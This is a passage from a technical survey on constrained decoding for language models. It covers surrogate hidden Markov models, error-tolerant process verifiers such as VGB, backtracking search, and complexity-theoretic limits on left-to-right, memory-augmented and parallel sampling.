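The LTLA method uses the language model's internal representation of the prefix to estimate the hidden state, and a hidden Markov model for everything after that. The table B is still reusable, and decoding takes only 14% longer than with the language model alone. The new surrogate's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 10 to 15% lower than a standard surrogate's. The improvement was largest, at 60%, for the next token alone, where lookahead matters least. The 15-bit limit also applies to LTLA. On CommonGen, BLEU rose from 29.0 to 32.1, and every sentence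 was valid with either surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues found the same link between fit and quality while training GeLaTo's surrogate. As the surrogate assigned higher probability to GPT-2's texts, the BLEU score of the constrained output rose. These are indirect measurements, because better sentences don't necessarily follow the conditional distribution more closely.

Sequential Monte Carlo with enough particles can correct the errors of even a poor surrogate. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* uses a hidden Markov model as the surrogate to propose tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct queries on 500 database questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a surrogate with 1,024 hidden states.

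| How tokens are proposed | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Masking with a length limit | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Surrogate | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With a single particle there is no correction, and the surrogate did worse than masking. The 3.6-point gap on 500 questions is weak evidence, but it fits the theory. On a JSON function-calling task, the surrogate's size also mattered less with more particles. With two particles, accuracy was 68.6% for 1,024 hidden states and 69.2% for 16,384. With 16 particles, it was 71.5% and 71.6%. Masking reached 69.7%.

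The surrogate slowed generation by a factor of 3.1 with 1,024 hidden states and 10.2 with 16,384, compared with 1.08 for masking. Fitting the surrogate, which is done once per language model, took two to five GPU-hours.

### Nondeterministic automata

The recursion needs a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic one. Suppose at least one of 20 keywords has to appear both before and after the word "and". A nondeterministic automaton can guess the keyword and needs only a few states for each one, while a deterministic automaton needs about a million states in total.

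Running the recursion directly on the nondeterministic automaton gives wrong probabilities. If two keywords each appear on both sides, the automaton accepts the text along two paths, and the recursion counts it twice. The database experiment above used a nondeterministic automaton and relied on the particle weights to correct the double counting. Its automaton for SQL had 31,858 states, and the program ran out of memory when building the deterministic version.

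Computing V̂ exactly is #P-hard for nondeterministic automata. This holds even for a model with one hidden state that writes every token with equal probability, because computing V̂ then amounts to counting the valid texts (Marzouk and de La Higuera, 2022, *Marginal Inference queries in Hidden Markov Models under context-free grammar constraints*).

In September 2026, Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, showed how to approximate V̂ in polynomial time. Their method, NFA-LM, works backwards from the end of the text and keeps a random sample of valid endings for each pair of automaton state and hidden state:

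1. It extends the sampled endings of the following pairs by one token at the front.
2. It discards some at random, so that each ending's chance of staying in the sample is proportional to its probability under the surrogate.
3. If an ending is reachable through several automaton states, it keeps only the copy that comes through the first of them in a fixed order. Each ending therefore counts once.
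4. It estimates the total probability of valid endings from the number that remain.

The method repeats this many times and combines the estimates with averages and medians. For any given text, with probability at least 1 − η, the estimates for all its prefixes are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the surrogate's true V̂. The running time is at most proportional to

|vocabulary| · n² · k³ · h² / ε²

times logarithmic factors in n, k, h and 1/η, where k is the number of states of the nondeterministic automaton.

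Sun and Meel also prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the output is within total variation distance n · ε of what exact values of V̂ would give. Their experiments used ε = 0.1 and texts of up to 64 tokens. At 64 tokens the bound is 6.4, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require an ε of about 0.00016 and raise the bound on the running time by a factor of about 400,000. The estimates were much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. On the 232 problems where brute force could compute the exact values in time, the largest relative error was 0.3%. Sun and Meel acknowledge that none of this limits the distance to the language model's own conditional distribution. Their surrogates had only 128 hidden states, enough for 7 bits about the prefix.

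The experiments covered 500 problems with ten kinds of constraint that need large deterministic automata. Each method had 256 seconds per problem, and GPT-5.6 Luna graded the valid texts from 1 to 4. These are the results for the model Gemma-4-E2B:

| Method | Valid texts out of 500 | Average seconds | Average grade of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 227 | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Masking (XGrammar) | 500 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
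| Ctrl-G | 217 | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 | 28.5 | 2.48 |

With masking, outputs often satisfied the constraint only near the length limit. One output repeated the word "end" dozens of times before adding the required keyword. Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's higher grade to its exact values of V̂. But errors of 0.3% are too small to make a visible difference, and Ctrl-G's average covers only the problems with smaller automata, which may have been easier.

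### Constraints that need a stack

If the text's length is limited, a finite automaton can track nested brackets by using one state for each possible sequence of open brackets, but with two types of bracket there are 2^d such sequences at depth d.

*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) gives a method, PASTA-G, that avoids this growth for deterministic pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack. The automaton must remove the top symbol of the stack before it can reach anything below. PASTA-G computes the probability that the model takes exactly u tokens to remove a given symbol, for every u and every pair of hidden states before and after the removal. It then combines these probabilities for the symbols on the stack, one by one. The result is exact, and the running time is polynomial in the length of the text and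 the sizes of the model and the automaton.

Polynomial time can still be impractical, because the table has an entry for every pair of hidden states. With 4,096 hidden states, 500 tokens, ten stack symbols and a single automaton state, the table would have 84 billion entries and take about 336 gigabytes at four bytes each. PASTA-G's results matched brute force in accuracy tests on models with two hidden states and texts of at most ten tokens. In a speed comparison on balanced brackets of one type, Ctrl-G's time and memory grew exponentially with the text length n, while PASTA-G's time grew quadratically and its memory linearly. The comparison is unfair to Ctrl-G, because an automaton needs only about n/2 states to count open brackets of one type. PASTA-G does have a real advantage with two or more types. Language-model tokens that combine several grammar symbols remain an open problem for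 PASTA-G.

For general context-free grammars, the difficulty is again counting a text more than once. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (Rivaud and Pachet, 2017) proves that sampling from a Markov model under a grammar is #P-complete in general, but tractable if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning each valid text has only one parse. Marzouk and de La Higuera give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for hidden Markov models and unambiguous grammars, and prove that the problem is NP-hard even when a text can have just two parses. An approximation algorithm for counting the texts of any context-free grammar appeared in 2026, but Sun and Meel report that its best known running time grows as n^57.

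### Two memories that multiply

For any fixed hidden Markov model and any fixed finite automaton, exact conditioning takes time proportional to the length of the text. Pachet and Roy identify this case as the boundary of their hardness result. The difficulty depends on how many combinations of model and automaton states a program has to track, since neither the model nor the constraint is hard on its own.

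In the SAT construction, the automaton is small, but an exact hidden Markov model would generally need on the order of 2^m hidden states to store the m bits of the assignment. A surrogate with 32,768 states can't store an assignment to 100 variables. Its V̂ would be nearly the same for satisfying and failing assignments, so with a softmax model Ctrl-G would in effect guess the assignment, as masking does.

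The knapsack constraint of Botta and colleagues has the opposite structure. Its coin-tossing model needs only one hidden state, but the automaton needs a state for each entry in the table of positions and sums, so the recursion is practical only when the numbers are small.

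## Verifiers that judge unfinished text

Ctrl-G and similar systems can estimate the continuation probability V only when an automaton or a grammar describes the constraint. No automaton recognises correct proofs or working test cases. For constraints like these, people usually train a neural network as the process verifier. They generate many texts with the model, check each finished one, and train the network to predict the result from a prefix. The network's output V̂ estimates V. How much computation it saves depends on how large its errors are and where they occur.

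### What a perfect verifier saves

A perfect process verifier can reduce the number of calls exponentially. Botta and colleagues (Proposition 1) consider a model that generates D bits by fair coin tosses, where only the string of all zeros is valid. Redrawing each bit until the verifier accepts it takes 2D calls on average, whereas redrawing whole strings until one is valid takes D · 2^D.

The reason is coverage, which is how many times more probable text is under the conditional distribution than under the model. This ratio is 2^D for the whole string of zeros but only 2 for each bit. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version. With exact values of V, the number of token draws needed for an exact sample is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the length H of the text times the largest ratio for any single token.

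A verifier that answers only yes or no does not preserve the distribution, because redrawing a token until it passes has the same effect as masking. Botta and colleagues illustrate this with strings that must contain at least one zero. The verifier accepts every bit before the last, and rejects a final 1 only if all the earlier bits are ones. The string of D − 1 ones followed by a 0 therefore comes out twice as often as any other. The error is tiny for long strings, but other constraints make it large, as in the five-bit masking example from Özgü and colleagues.

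The count of 2D calls also excludes the computation inside the verifier. For the knapsack constraint, the procedure makes few model calls only because the verifier solves an NP-hard problem.

Using a trained verifier moves much of the computation to training. If one text in 2^40 is valid, a training set of 10,000 texts will almost certainly contain no valid text, and the network will learn to output zero everywhere. Finding one valid example takes 1/p texts on average, where p is the acceptance probability, and rejection sampling would need no more than that to finish. Training can still be worthwhile if one verifier serves many requests, or if what it learns on easy prompts carries over to hard ones, which has to be tested empirically.

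### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a nearly perfect V̂ still produces a badly wrong distribution. The model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a text is valid if it contains no c. A valid prefix with k letters left has V = (2/3)^k. The estimate V̂ equals V except when the prefix ends in a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

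The obvious way to use V̂ is token-by-token sampling, which draws each token with probability proportional to p(token | prefix) · V̂(prefix + token). With ε = 0.1, this procedure never produces a c, but it produces an a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. The expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, whereas the random variation in their number grows only as √H. The total variation distance from the conditional distribution therefore grows in proportion to ε · √H until it gets close to 1.

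| Length H | Average number of a's, conditional distribution | Average number of a's, token-by-token sampling | Standard deviation | Total variation distance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,310 | 25 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

Every output is valid, so a user who checks texts one at a time would never notice the problem.

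A verifier can also detect an error too late to prevent it. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' tasks, a text consists of segments of four or five bits. The last bit of a segment is 1 if the bits before it contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, and a text is valid if every segment ends in 0. The second-to-last bit settles whether a segment will be valid, but recognising this requires computing a parity, which neural networks learn slowly. Once the last bit is written, the verifier only has to check whether it is 0. A partly trained verifier therefore gives no guidance on the second-to-last bit and rejects an invalid segment only after the last one.

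Token-by-token sampling then gets each segment wrong half the time. It can't undo a mistake, so it has to start again from the beginning, and it needs about 1,000 attempts to get ten segments right. A procedure that could erase the last bit or two would need about two tries per segment.

### Going back at random

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, adds this kind of backtracking to token-by-token sampling. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and the finished texts as leaves, and walks through the tree at random. Each step goes as follows:

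1. With probability 1/2, VGB stays where it is. This is a technical device that makes the walk settle into a stable distribution.
2. Otherwise, it gives the move back to the previous prefix a weight of V̂(prefix), and each move forward a weight of p(token | prefix) · V̂(prefix + token).
3. It picks one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

After a fixed number of steps, VGB returns the current text if it is finished and otherwise starts again.

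If V̂ is too high for some prefix, the walk enters that prefix too often but also steps back from it too often. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, VGB still chooses a more often when it moves forward. But when it moves from a prefix ending in a, it goes back 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a prefix ending in b.

In the long run, the two effects cancel exactly at the finished texts. Multiplying all the weights at each prefix by the model's probability of that prefix gives the move from a prefix to a longer one the same weight as the move back, namely p(longer prefix) · V̂(longer prefix). A random walk with symmetric weights spends time at each place in proportion to the total weight of the moves available there. A finished text x has only one move, back to its parent, with weight p(x) · V̂(x). If an exact outcome verifier supplies V̂ for finished texts, this weight is p(x)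 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one, so the walk visits finished texts in the proportions of the conditional distribution. Errors at unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Their walk handled uniform models and yes-or-no constraints, such as whether an assignment satisfies a formula, and it used approximate counts of the solutions in place of V̂. The earlier method of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani never revised a bit after choosing it, so every count had to be very accurate. The Sinclair–Jerrum walk can reach any desired accuracy even if the counts are off by a large constant factor.

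Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the outcome verifier is exact and that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V at every prefix. Up to logarithmic factors, VGB then needs a number of steps proportional to

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

Such a run ends at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). When it does, the text's distribution is within total variation distance δ of the conditional distribution. Neither bound depends on p.

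The proof bounds the walk's conductance, which measures how easily it can leave any part of the tree. The walk can leave the branch below a prefix only by moving back from that prefix. With exact values of V, each level of the branch has the same total weight as that move, because V at a prefix is the average of V one token later. There are at most H levels, so the walk leaves the branch at a rate of at least about 1/H. Errors in V̂ can lower this rate by a factor of (1 + ε)². The time to settle grows as the inverse square of the rate, which gives H² · (1 + ε)⁴.

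Most runs end at an unfinished text, so a user has to repeat the run on the order of H times, for a total of about H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts reduces this to about H². Rohatgi and colleagues write that H² "may be a fundamental barrier" for algorithms like VGB, but they do not prove this, and they list whether the dependence on H can be improved as an open question.

The H² comes from VGB's random walk. With a perfect verifier, the weights of the forward moves add up to the weight of the backward move, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. Such a walk needs H² moves on average to reach a distance of H, or 250,000 for a text of 500 tokens. With the same verifier, token-by-token sampling would be exact and need 500 steps. Rejection sampling generates about H/p tokens, so it also takes less work than VGB when p is above roughly 1/H, or 0.2% for 500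 tokens.

The theorem's assumption is also demanding. To be within any constant factor of V, V̂ must be zero exactly where V is zero. Such a verifier distinguishes the prefixes that the model can still complete to a text in A from those it can't, so it can be as hard to compute as V itself.

### Weaker assumptions about the errors

Training a network does not normally guarantee an accurate output for every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which needs only average accuracy. At each position, the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ over prefixes of texts from the conditional distribution must be at most 1 + ε. The theorem doesn't need an outcome verifier.

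The conclusion is also weaker. For all but a fraction δ of the conditional distribution, VGB generates each text with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its correct probability. VGB is therefore unlikely to miss the typical valid texts, but it can give them very uneven probabilities. The number of steps grows as H⁵/δ⁴. For 500 tokens and δ = 0.1, that is more than 10^17 steps, ignoring constant factors, though Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise the powers of H.

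Three assumptions that sound more natural are too weak to allow any efficient algorithm. The theorems that show this concern general targets, which may favour some texts over others without excluding any.

Training on texts that the model writes tends to control the *average relative error over the model's own texts*. This average can be small even when the error is concentrated on the prefixes that lead to the target's texts. Suppose the target contains only texts that begin with H/2 zeros, and half its probability is on one secret ending. A V̂ with no information about the secret can have an average error of 2^(−H/2), because the model so rarely writes the opening zeros.

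*Small absolute error.* Suppose exactly one string of H bits is valid, and V̂ is zero for the first half of the text and exact for the second half. For H = 100, V̂ is never off by more than 10^−15, yet finding a prefix where V̂ is above zero takes on the order of 10^15 queries.

*A small mean squared error in the logarithm of V̂* is not enough, even if the error is small on both the model's texts and the target's. In Rohatgi and colleagues' counterexample, a procedure that can't test finished texts gives almost no probability to texts that make up a quarter of the target.

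A bound on the verifier's absolute error is enough if it is small relative to p. If V̂ is never off by more than ε · p and the user knows p, then adding ε · p to every value of V̂ satisfies the assumption of the second theorem with 2ε in place of ε. So on a hard prompt where p is one in a million, the verifier's errors have to be well below one in a million.

### One-step errors and total errors

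Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the error of V̂ differently. The true V at a prefix equals the average of V one token later, so they compare V̂ at a prefix with the average of V̂ one token later and call the discrepancy the Bellman error. This error is at most ε if the two values are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. Zhu and Lu prove that the total variation distance between token-by-token sampling and the target is then at most 2εH, so sampling is exact when ε = 0.

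They also prove two exponential lower bounds. The first assumes only that V̂ changes by at most a factor of L from one token to the next, with no limit on the one-step error. In the worst case, any procedure that gets within distance 1/3 of the target needs on the order of L^(2H/3) queries. The procedure may sample tokens after any prefix and look up V̂, but it must have visited every prefix of the text it returns.

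The proof hides a secret string in the first two thirds of the text. The model picks each letter uniformly from L options, and V̂ is the same for all prefixes of that part. In the last third, V̂ grows by a factor of L at each step if the text began with the secret and shrinks by a factor of L otherwise. Texts that begin with the secret have just over half of the target's probability, so a good sampler has to find the secret among L^(2H/3) candidates. With L = 2 and H = 60, this takes at least 180 billion tries.

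The second bound assumes a one-step error of at most ε. The same construction, with 1 + ε in place of L, gives (1 + ε)^(2H/3). The proof uses an alphabet of 1 + ε letters, so it covers only whole-number values of ε, but the important cases have a small ε. A similar construction with coin tosses covers those cases and also works for a yes-or-no constraint.

Let the model toss 500 coins. If the first 54 bits match a secret, every ending is valid. Otherwise, the last 54 bits must all be 0. About half of the conditional distribution then consists of texts that begin with the secret. After the first 54 bits, the true V is either 1 or 2^−54, but V̂ is 2^−27 in both cases. Over the next 392 bits, it moves to the correct value by at most 5% per bit, and from there on it is exact. The one-step error never exceeds 5%, yet a sampler within distance 1/3 of the conditional distribution has to try about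 3 · 10^15 prefixes. (Writing some valid text is easy, since any text that ends in 54 zeros will do.)

VGB works well in the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, even though the one-step error there is also 5%, except at the last letter. One-step errors can multiply along the text, so a prefix with k tokens to go can have a total error of up to a factor of (1 + ε)^k. In the coin example the errors are all in the same direction, and V̂ ends up wrong by a factor of 2^27, or about 134 million, whereas in the three-letter example they cancel and V̂ is never off by more than 10%. VGB's theorem assumes a bound on the total error, so it does not cover the coin example, and the two papers do not contradict each other.

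If the one-step error is at most 1/H, the total error can't exceed (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than 2.72. Zhu and Lu prove that polynomial cost is then possible. Their bound for sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many weighted texts side by side, says that the number of texts needed is at most

L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

With ε = 1/H, the exponential factor stays below e⁶, or about 400, but the bound is still very large in practice. With L = 2, H = 500 and δ = 0.01, it allows for 630 million texts.

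Another of their methods generates whole texts token by token with the help of V̂, then corrects the distribution by accepting or rejecting each new text, as in Markov chain Monte Carlo. Its running time is proportional to L · H³ and grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. VGB's running time grows at the same rate under these assumptions. However, these upper bounds apply only to targets that give every text some weight, because a limit of L on how fast V̂ can change rules out strict constraints, where one wrong token takes V̂ to zero.

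### Brackets and test cases

Botta and colleagues tested a simpler form of backtracking. When a trained verifier rejects the current prefix, their procedure erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely ones, and continues. It can do this only a fixed number of times, so it doesn't guarantee valid text.

The first experiment used a small transformer trained on balanced strings of 32 round and square brackets, with round ones much more common. The transformer then had to complete prefixes with mostly square brackets. The verifier was a single linear layer that took the transformer's internal representation of the prefix as input. It was trained on 792 labelled examples and judged 93% of new ones correctly.

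On prefixes where the model had already made a mistake, it completed 33% of the strings correctly without backtracking. With up to four corrections of six tokens each, this rose to 92%. On 10,000 new prefixes, four corrections of four tokens each reduced errors from 462 to 200. When the sampler already excluded the least likely tokens, errors fell less, from 240 to 179.

The second experiment used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes programs. Each prompt contained a randomly named Python function that appends an item to a list, and asked for eight test cases. The score was the number of different correct test cases divided by the 800 requested.

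| Procedure | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 66.0% | 4.2 |
| Backtracking, random verifier | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 71.4% | 1.1 |
| Backtracking, exact verifier | 71.9% | 2.2 |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% | 3.8 |

The random verifier brought almost no improvement, so the gain does not come from rewriting alone. The trained verifier did nearly as well as the exact one, which suggests that the remaining errors come mainly from the model. But the gain of 5.4 points over sampling without a verifier is not much larger than the standard error. The evidence is stronger at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely and so causes more mistakes. There, backtracking raised the score from 26.9% to 44.0%, with standard errors below 3 points.

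Rohatgi and colleagues ran VGB on similar tasks but looked at both the validity and the distribution of the outputs. Their implementation stops at the first finished text it reaches. This saves steps but can bias the distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover their implementation.

In the bracket experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues, square brackets were more common than round ones, and the model had to complete a prefix of 16 round brackets. They trained the verifier on 10,000 completions of that prefix. They then compared VGB with methods that generate several candidate blocks of text at a time and use V̂ to choose among them. They tried many block sizes and numbers of candidates, using up to roughly as many model queries as VGB. No setting matched VGB on both the share of correct completions and the number of distinct ones.

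The experiments on 12 other prefixes, which the model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time, added an exact check of the finished text. Once the verifier had some training, VGB's placement of opening brackets matched the conditional distribution more closely than token-by-token sampling did, and VGB took fewer steps than rejection sampling.

The experiment on Python test cases used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with 1,000 valid outputs per method in each of 20 runs. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-by-token sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of object the test cases used, and 37% of outputs were distinct for both.

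VGB can also improve on masking without any training. One task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". Rohatgi and colleagues set V̂ to zero for prefixes that contained an "e", and otherwise to a constant α raised to the number of tokens remaining. Token-by-token sampling with this V̂ is the same as masking for any α, but in VGB α controls how often the walk goes back. Over a wide range of values of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking.

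### How far back a search has to go

Someone who needs only one valid text does not have to preserve the distribution, and can backtrack much more simply. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) finds the optimal strategy for this task. In its model, a procedure can return to any partial text it has seen and draw a random continuation from there. The aim is to reach a target with the fewest draws on average.

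Let OPT(prefix) be the average number of draws that the best strategy needs from a given prefix. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that the following procedure is optimal. It keeps one current prefix, draws a continuation, and moves to it if it has a lower OPT. Otherwise, it discards the continuation and draws again from the same prefix. The procedure never returns to an earlier prefix, so everything it has seen forms a caterpillar-shaped tree, with one long path and short dead ends.

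For the proof, suppose the best plan after drawing a new prefix were to go back and continue from an older one. That plan was already available before the draw, so following it then would have been at least as good. A best plan therefore never needs to keep several branches open.

Their example of why backtracking matters is much like the string-of-zeros example. A path has n steps, and each draw either advances one step or lands in a dead end, with equal probability. The optimal procedure takes 2n draws on average, while independent attempts without backtracking need on the order of 2^n.

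OPT can rank prefixes differently from V. If a prefix needs 20 more coin tosses to come up zero, V is about one in a million, but OPT is only 40, because the procedure can redraw each toss. If a prefix needs a single token with probability 0.001, V is 0.001 and OPT is 1,000. A search guided by V would rank the second prefix higher, although the first needs far fewer draws.

Computing OPT exactly requires going through every possible prefix, which is infeasible for a language model. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that noisy estimates are enough for a search that uses an amount of computation polynomial in OPT, if the search can repeat each estimate and the errors are independent. If an adversary chooses the errors, even estimates within a factor of 1 ± ε are not enough. At the start of a path of 500 steps, OPT is 1,000 and one step forward lowers it by only 0.2%, so an error of 1% can hide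 five steps of progress. VGB tolerates constant-factor errors because it uses V instead, which can double with one correct bit.

Azarmehr and colleagues tested a more error-tolerant version of the procedure on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to get 24. It solved 81% of the puzzles with an average of 15,300 tokens. Tree of Thoughts, an established method that keeps several partial solutions open, solved 74% with an average of 19,200. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its figures are from the better of two runs.

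## Limits set by writing order, private memory and parallel steps

VGB and the caterpillar search can erase tokens they have already written. An ordinary language model only adds tokens at the end, and it can store a decision only in the text. Some distributions are therefore hard for it to sample from, even though a short program can sample from them quickly.

### A number before its factors

Gabriel Wu's *Theoretical Limitations of Autoregressive Models* (2023) gives the example of choosing two random primes of equal length and writing them together with their product. The task is easy if the model writes the primes first. For each digit, it can try random completions until one gives a prime, then write the next digit of that prime. Once both primes are in the text, it can multiply them.

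Writing the product before its factors is much harder. The model could choose two primes internally while computing the first digit of the product, but it can't carry them over to the next digit. When it reaches the factors, it has only the product to work from.

If an efficient model could still follow the correct distribution, anyone could use it to factor a product of two such primes. They would start a text with the product and let the model continue, since the only correct continuation is the pair of factors. Nobody knows a fast way to factor such products on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography relies on there being none.

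Wu proves that allowing errors helps very little, even if the model favours products that are easy to factor. If the model's continuations factor a random product with average probability below ε, the total variation distance from the correct distribution is more than 1 − √ε. For ε = 1/10,000, the distance is above 0.99. Producing any one valid text is still trivial, since the model can always write "15, 3, 5".

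Arnon and colleagues generalise the example to pairs f(x), x, where x is a random string of m bits and f is a one-way function. They define a sequential sampler as a left-to-right writer that, at each position, runs an efficient program on all the text so far, using fresh random bits. If such a sampler could write these pairs, one could find an x with f(x) = y by starting the text with y. They prove that if the sampler's KL divergence from the target is K bits, this method succeeds with probability at least 2^(−K) on average. Even at a divergence of 10 bits, it would invert f about once in 1,000 attempts, which is far too often for a one-way function.

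The argument covers any model that can only sample its next token, so it is more general than the limits in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020), which apply to models that can compute next-token probabilities.

### When left-to-right writing is possible

Arnon and colleagues also give an exact criterion for which distributions an efficient sequential sampler can approximate. It builds on 2012 work by Vadhan and Zheng and uses entropy, the average unpredictability of a random text in bits. The next-block pseudoentropy is the sum, over all positions, of how unpredictable the next token could be, given the true text before it, without any efficient test noticing the difference. An efficient sequential sampler with a small KL divergence exists if and only if this sum is close to the true entropy.

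A pseudorandom generator shows how far pseudoentropy can exceed true entropy. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. With a seed of 128 bits and an output of 10,000 bits, the true entropy is at most 128 bits, but each next bit looks like a coin toss, so the pseudoentropy is 10,000 bits. The gap is at least 9,872 bits. A sampler that just tosses coins has a KL divergence equal to this gap, and by the theorem, no efficient sequential sampler can do noticeably better. Writing the bits in another fixed order does not help.

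A user would never notice this failure, because no efficient test distinguishes the coin tosses from the real output. In the factoring example, however, anyone can check the answer by multiplying.

The criterion doesn't depend on how a model was trained, but proving that a particular distribution has a large gap requires an unproved assumption. This is because if every efficiently computable function were easy to invert on typical inputs, every distribution that a program can sample efficiently would also have an efficient sequential sampler.

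### A few bits of private memory

A sampler with private memory can pass information from one position to the next without showing it in the text. The internal values that language models cache during generation don't count as private memory, because the model could recompute them from the visible text.

Arnon and colleagues prove that k bits of private memory can save a factor of at most about 2^k in the size of the sampler, apart from factors polynomial in the text length, vocabulary size and required accuracy. Their proof replaces the memory with a simulation that starts again for every new token:

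1. It runs the original sampler's first step many times, and keeps the memory contents from the runs that produced the actual first token.
2. It draws new memory contents from those it kept, runs the second step from each, and again keeps the ones that match the text.
3. It continues in this way up to the current position, draws one memory content from the last list, and uses it to write the next token.

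A small correction gives every possible memory content some probability, so the simulation can continue even when no run matches.

For hidden Markov models, the forward algorithm does the same job exactly. The general construction needs about 200 billion runs for each earlier position when the text has 500 bits, the memory has 10 bits and the KL divergence must be at most 0.01. Each additional bit of memory doubles this number. If the number of memory bits, k, grows only as the logarithm of the text length, 2^k is polynomial in that length, so the cryptographic limits still apply.

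The factor of 2^k may not always be necessary. Arnon and colleagues prove that estimating an unknown distribution over memory contents from samples takes on the order of 2^k samples, but a sampler might not need to estimate it. The pseudorandom generator suggests that a large factor is unavoidable in some cases, because a sampler that stores the seed can write the output easily, while one without memory seems to have to search all possible seeds.

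### Inserting tokens anywhere

An insertional sampler can place each new token anywhere in the text, but its only memory is the text itself. It solves the factoring problem by writing the factors first and then inserting the product in front of them. The same method works for every pair f(x), x.

Arnon and colleagues show that insertion can even hide a seed, using a specially built pseudorandom generator. The sampler writes groups of random bits and uses the parity of each group as one bit of the seed. It then computes the generator's long output from the seed and appends it to the text. Finally, it inserts a random bit directly before or after each original bit, choosing the side at random. When the two bits in a pair differ, the finished text doesn't reveal which is the original, and one such pair is enough to hide the group's parity. With groups of 40 bits, the chance that a given group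 has no such pair is about one in a trillion.

Some distributions remain out of reach for insertional samplers. Arnon and colleagues construct a text in which every token contains a piece of x and a piece of f(x). Any half of the tokens determines f(x), but the tokens in any half chosen in advance give no information about x. An insertional sampler that has written half of the text has therefore fixed f(x), and must invert f to write the rest.

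This proof assumes a one-way function that takes more than about 2^√m steps to invert on inputs of m bits. It also needs an enormous vocabulary. For a text of 500 tokens, each token has to carry 509 bits, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17. Arnon and colleagues don't know whether such large tokens are necessary.

### Working notes

A model that writes notes before its answer can avoid these limits while still writing from left to right. It chooses the primes in its notes, then writes the product followed by the factors in its answer. A program deletes the notes before the user sees the answer. If each token covers three digits, 100 tokens are enough for two 150-digit primes.

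This works for every distribution that an ordinary program can sample efficiently. The notes record the program's random bits, which determine each token of the answer. A left-to-right model can also imitate insertion by writing each token with its position, for another program to sort. Arnon and colleagues rule this out by requiring their samplers to produce the final text directly.

Constrained decoding can prevent a model from writing notes before its answer. If a mask enforces a JSON schema from the first token, and the schema puts the product before the factors, the model faces the hard version of the task, in which it must write the product before it has written the factors anywhere. Starting the mask after the notes avoids this problem, as does putting the factors first in the schema.

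Notes help only when the model can choose the secret. If the constraint requires the text to begin with a number supplied by the user, the model still has to factor that number. For the same reason, notes alone don't solve the knapsack and SAT constraints.

When writing a mystery story, a left-to-right model can invent the clues first and then choose a culprit who fits them, as long as working out who fits isn't computationally hard. Nobody can factor a large product by looking at it, but readers of mystery stories regularly work out the culprit from the clues. Wu also expects left-to-right models to fail at mystery stories, because an author would choose the culprit before inventing the clues, but that conclusion is too strong.

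### Why prefixes allow little parallel speed-up

Writing order also affects how many rounds a procedure needs when it calls the model many times in parallel. The procedure must choose all the calls in a round before it sees any of their results.

Anari, Gao and Rubinstein (2024) explain in *Parallel Sampling via Counting* why access to prefixes alone gives no significant speed-up in the worst case. Suppose the model always writes the same secret text. A call with a prefix of this text reveals the next token, but a call with any other prefix reveals nothing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one call gives the next token, and getting the token after that in the same round takes 50,000 more calls, one for each possible next token. A third token takes another 2.5 billion calls. The number of rounds therefore stays nearly proportional to the length of the text.

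Speculative decoding speeds up ordinary models in practice. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one round. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the bound concerns a text that no small model can predict.

If the model can give the distribution of any token given any set of other tokens, the procedure can find the secret text in only one round by querying every position separately, with no other tokens filled in.

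### Any-order access still needs many rounds

Anari and colleagues prove that, even with this access, some other distributions over n-bit strings take about n^(1/3) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, if each round has a polynomial number of calls. The bound is information-theoretic and applies even to finding a single string with nonzero probability.

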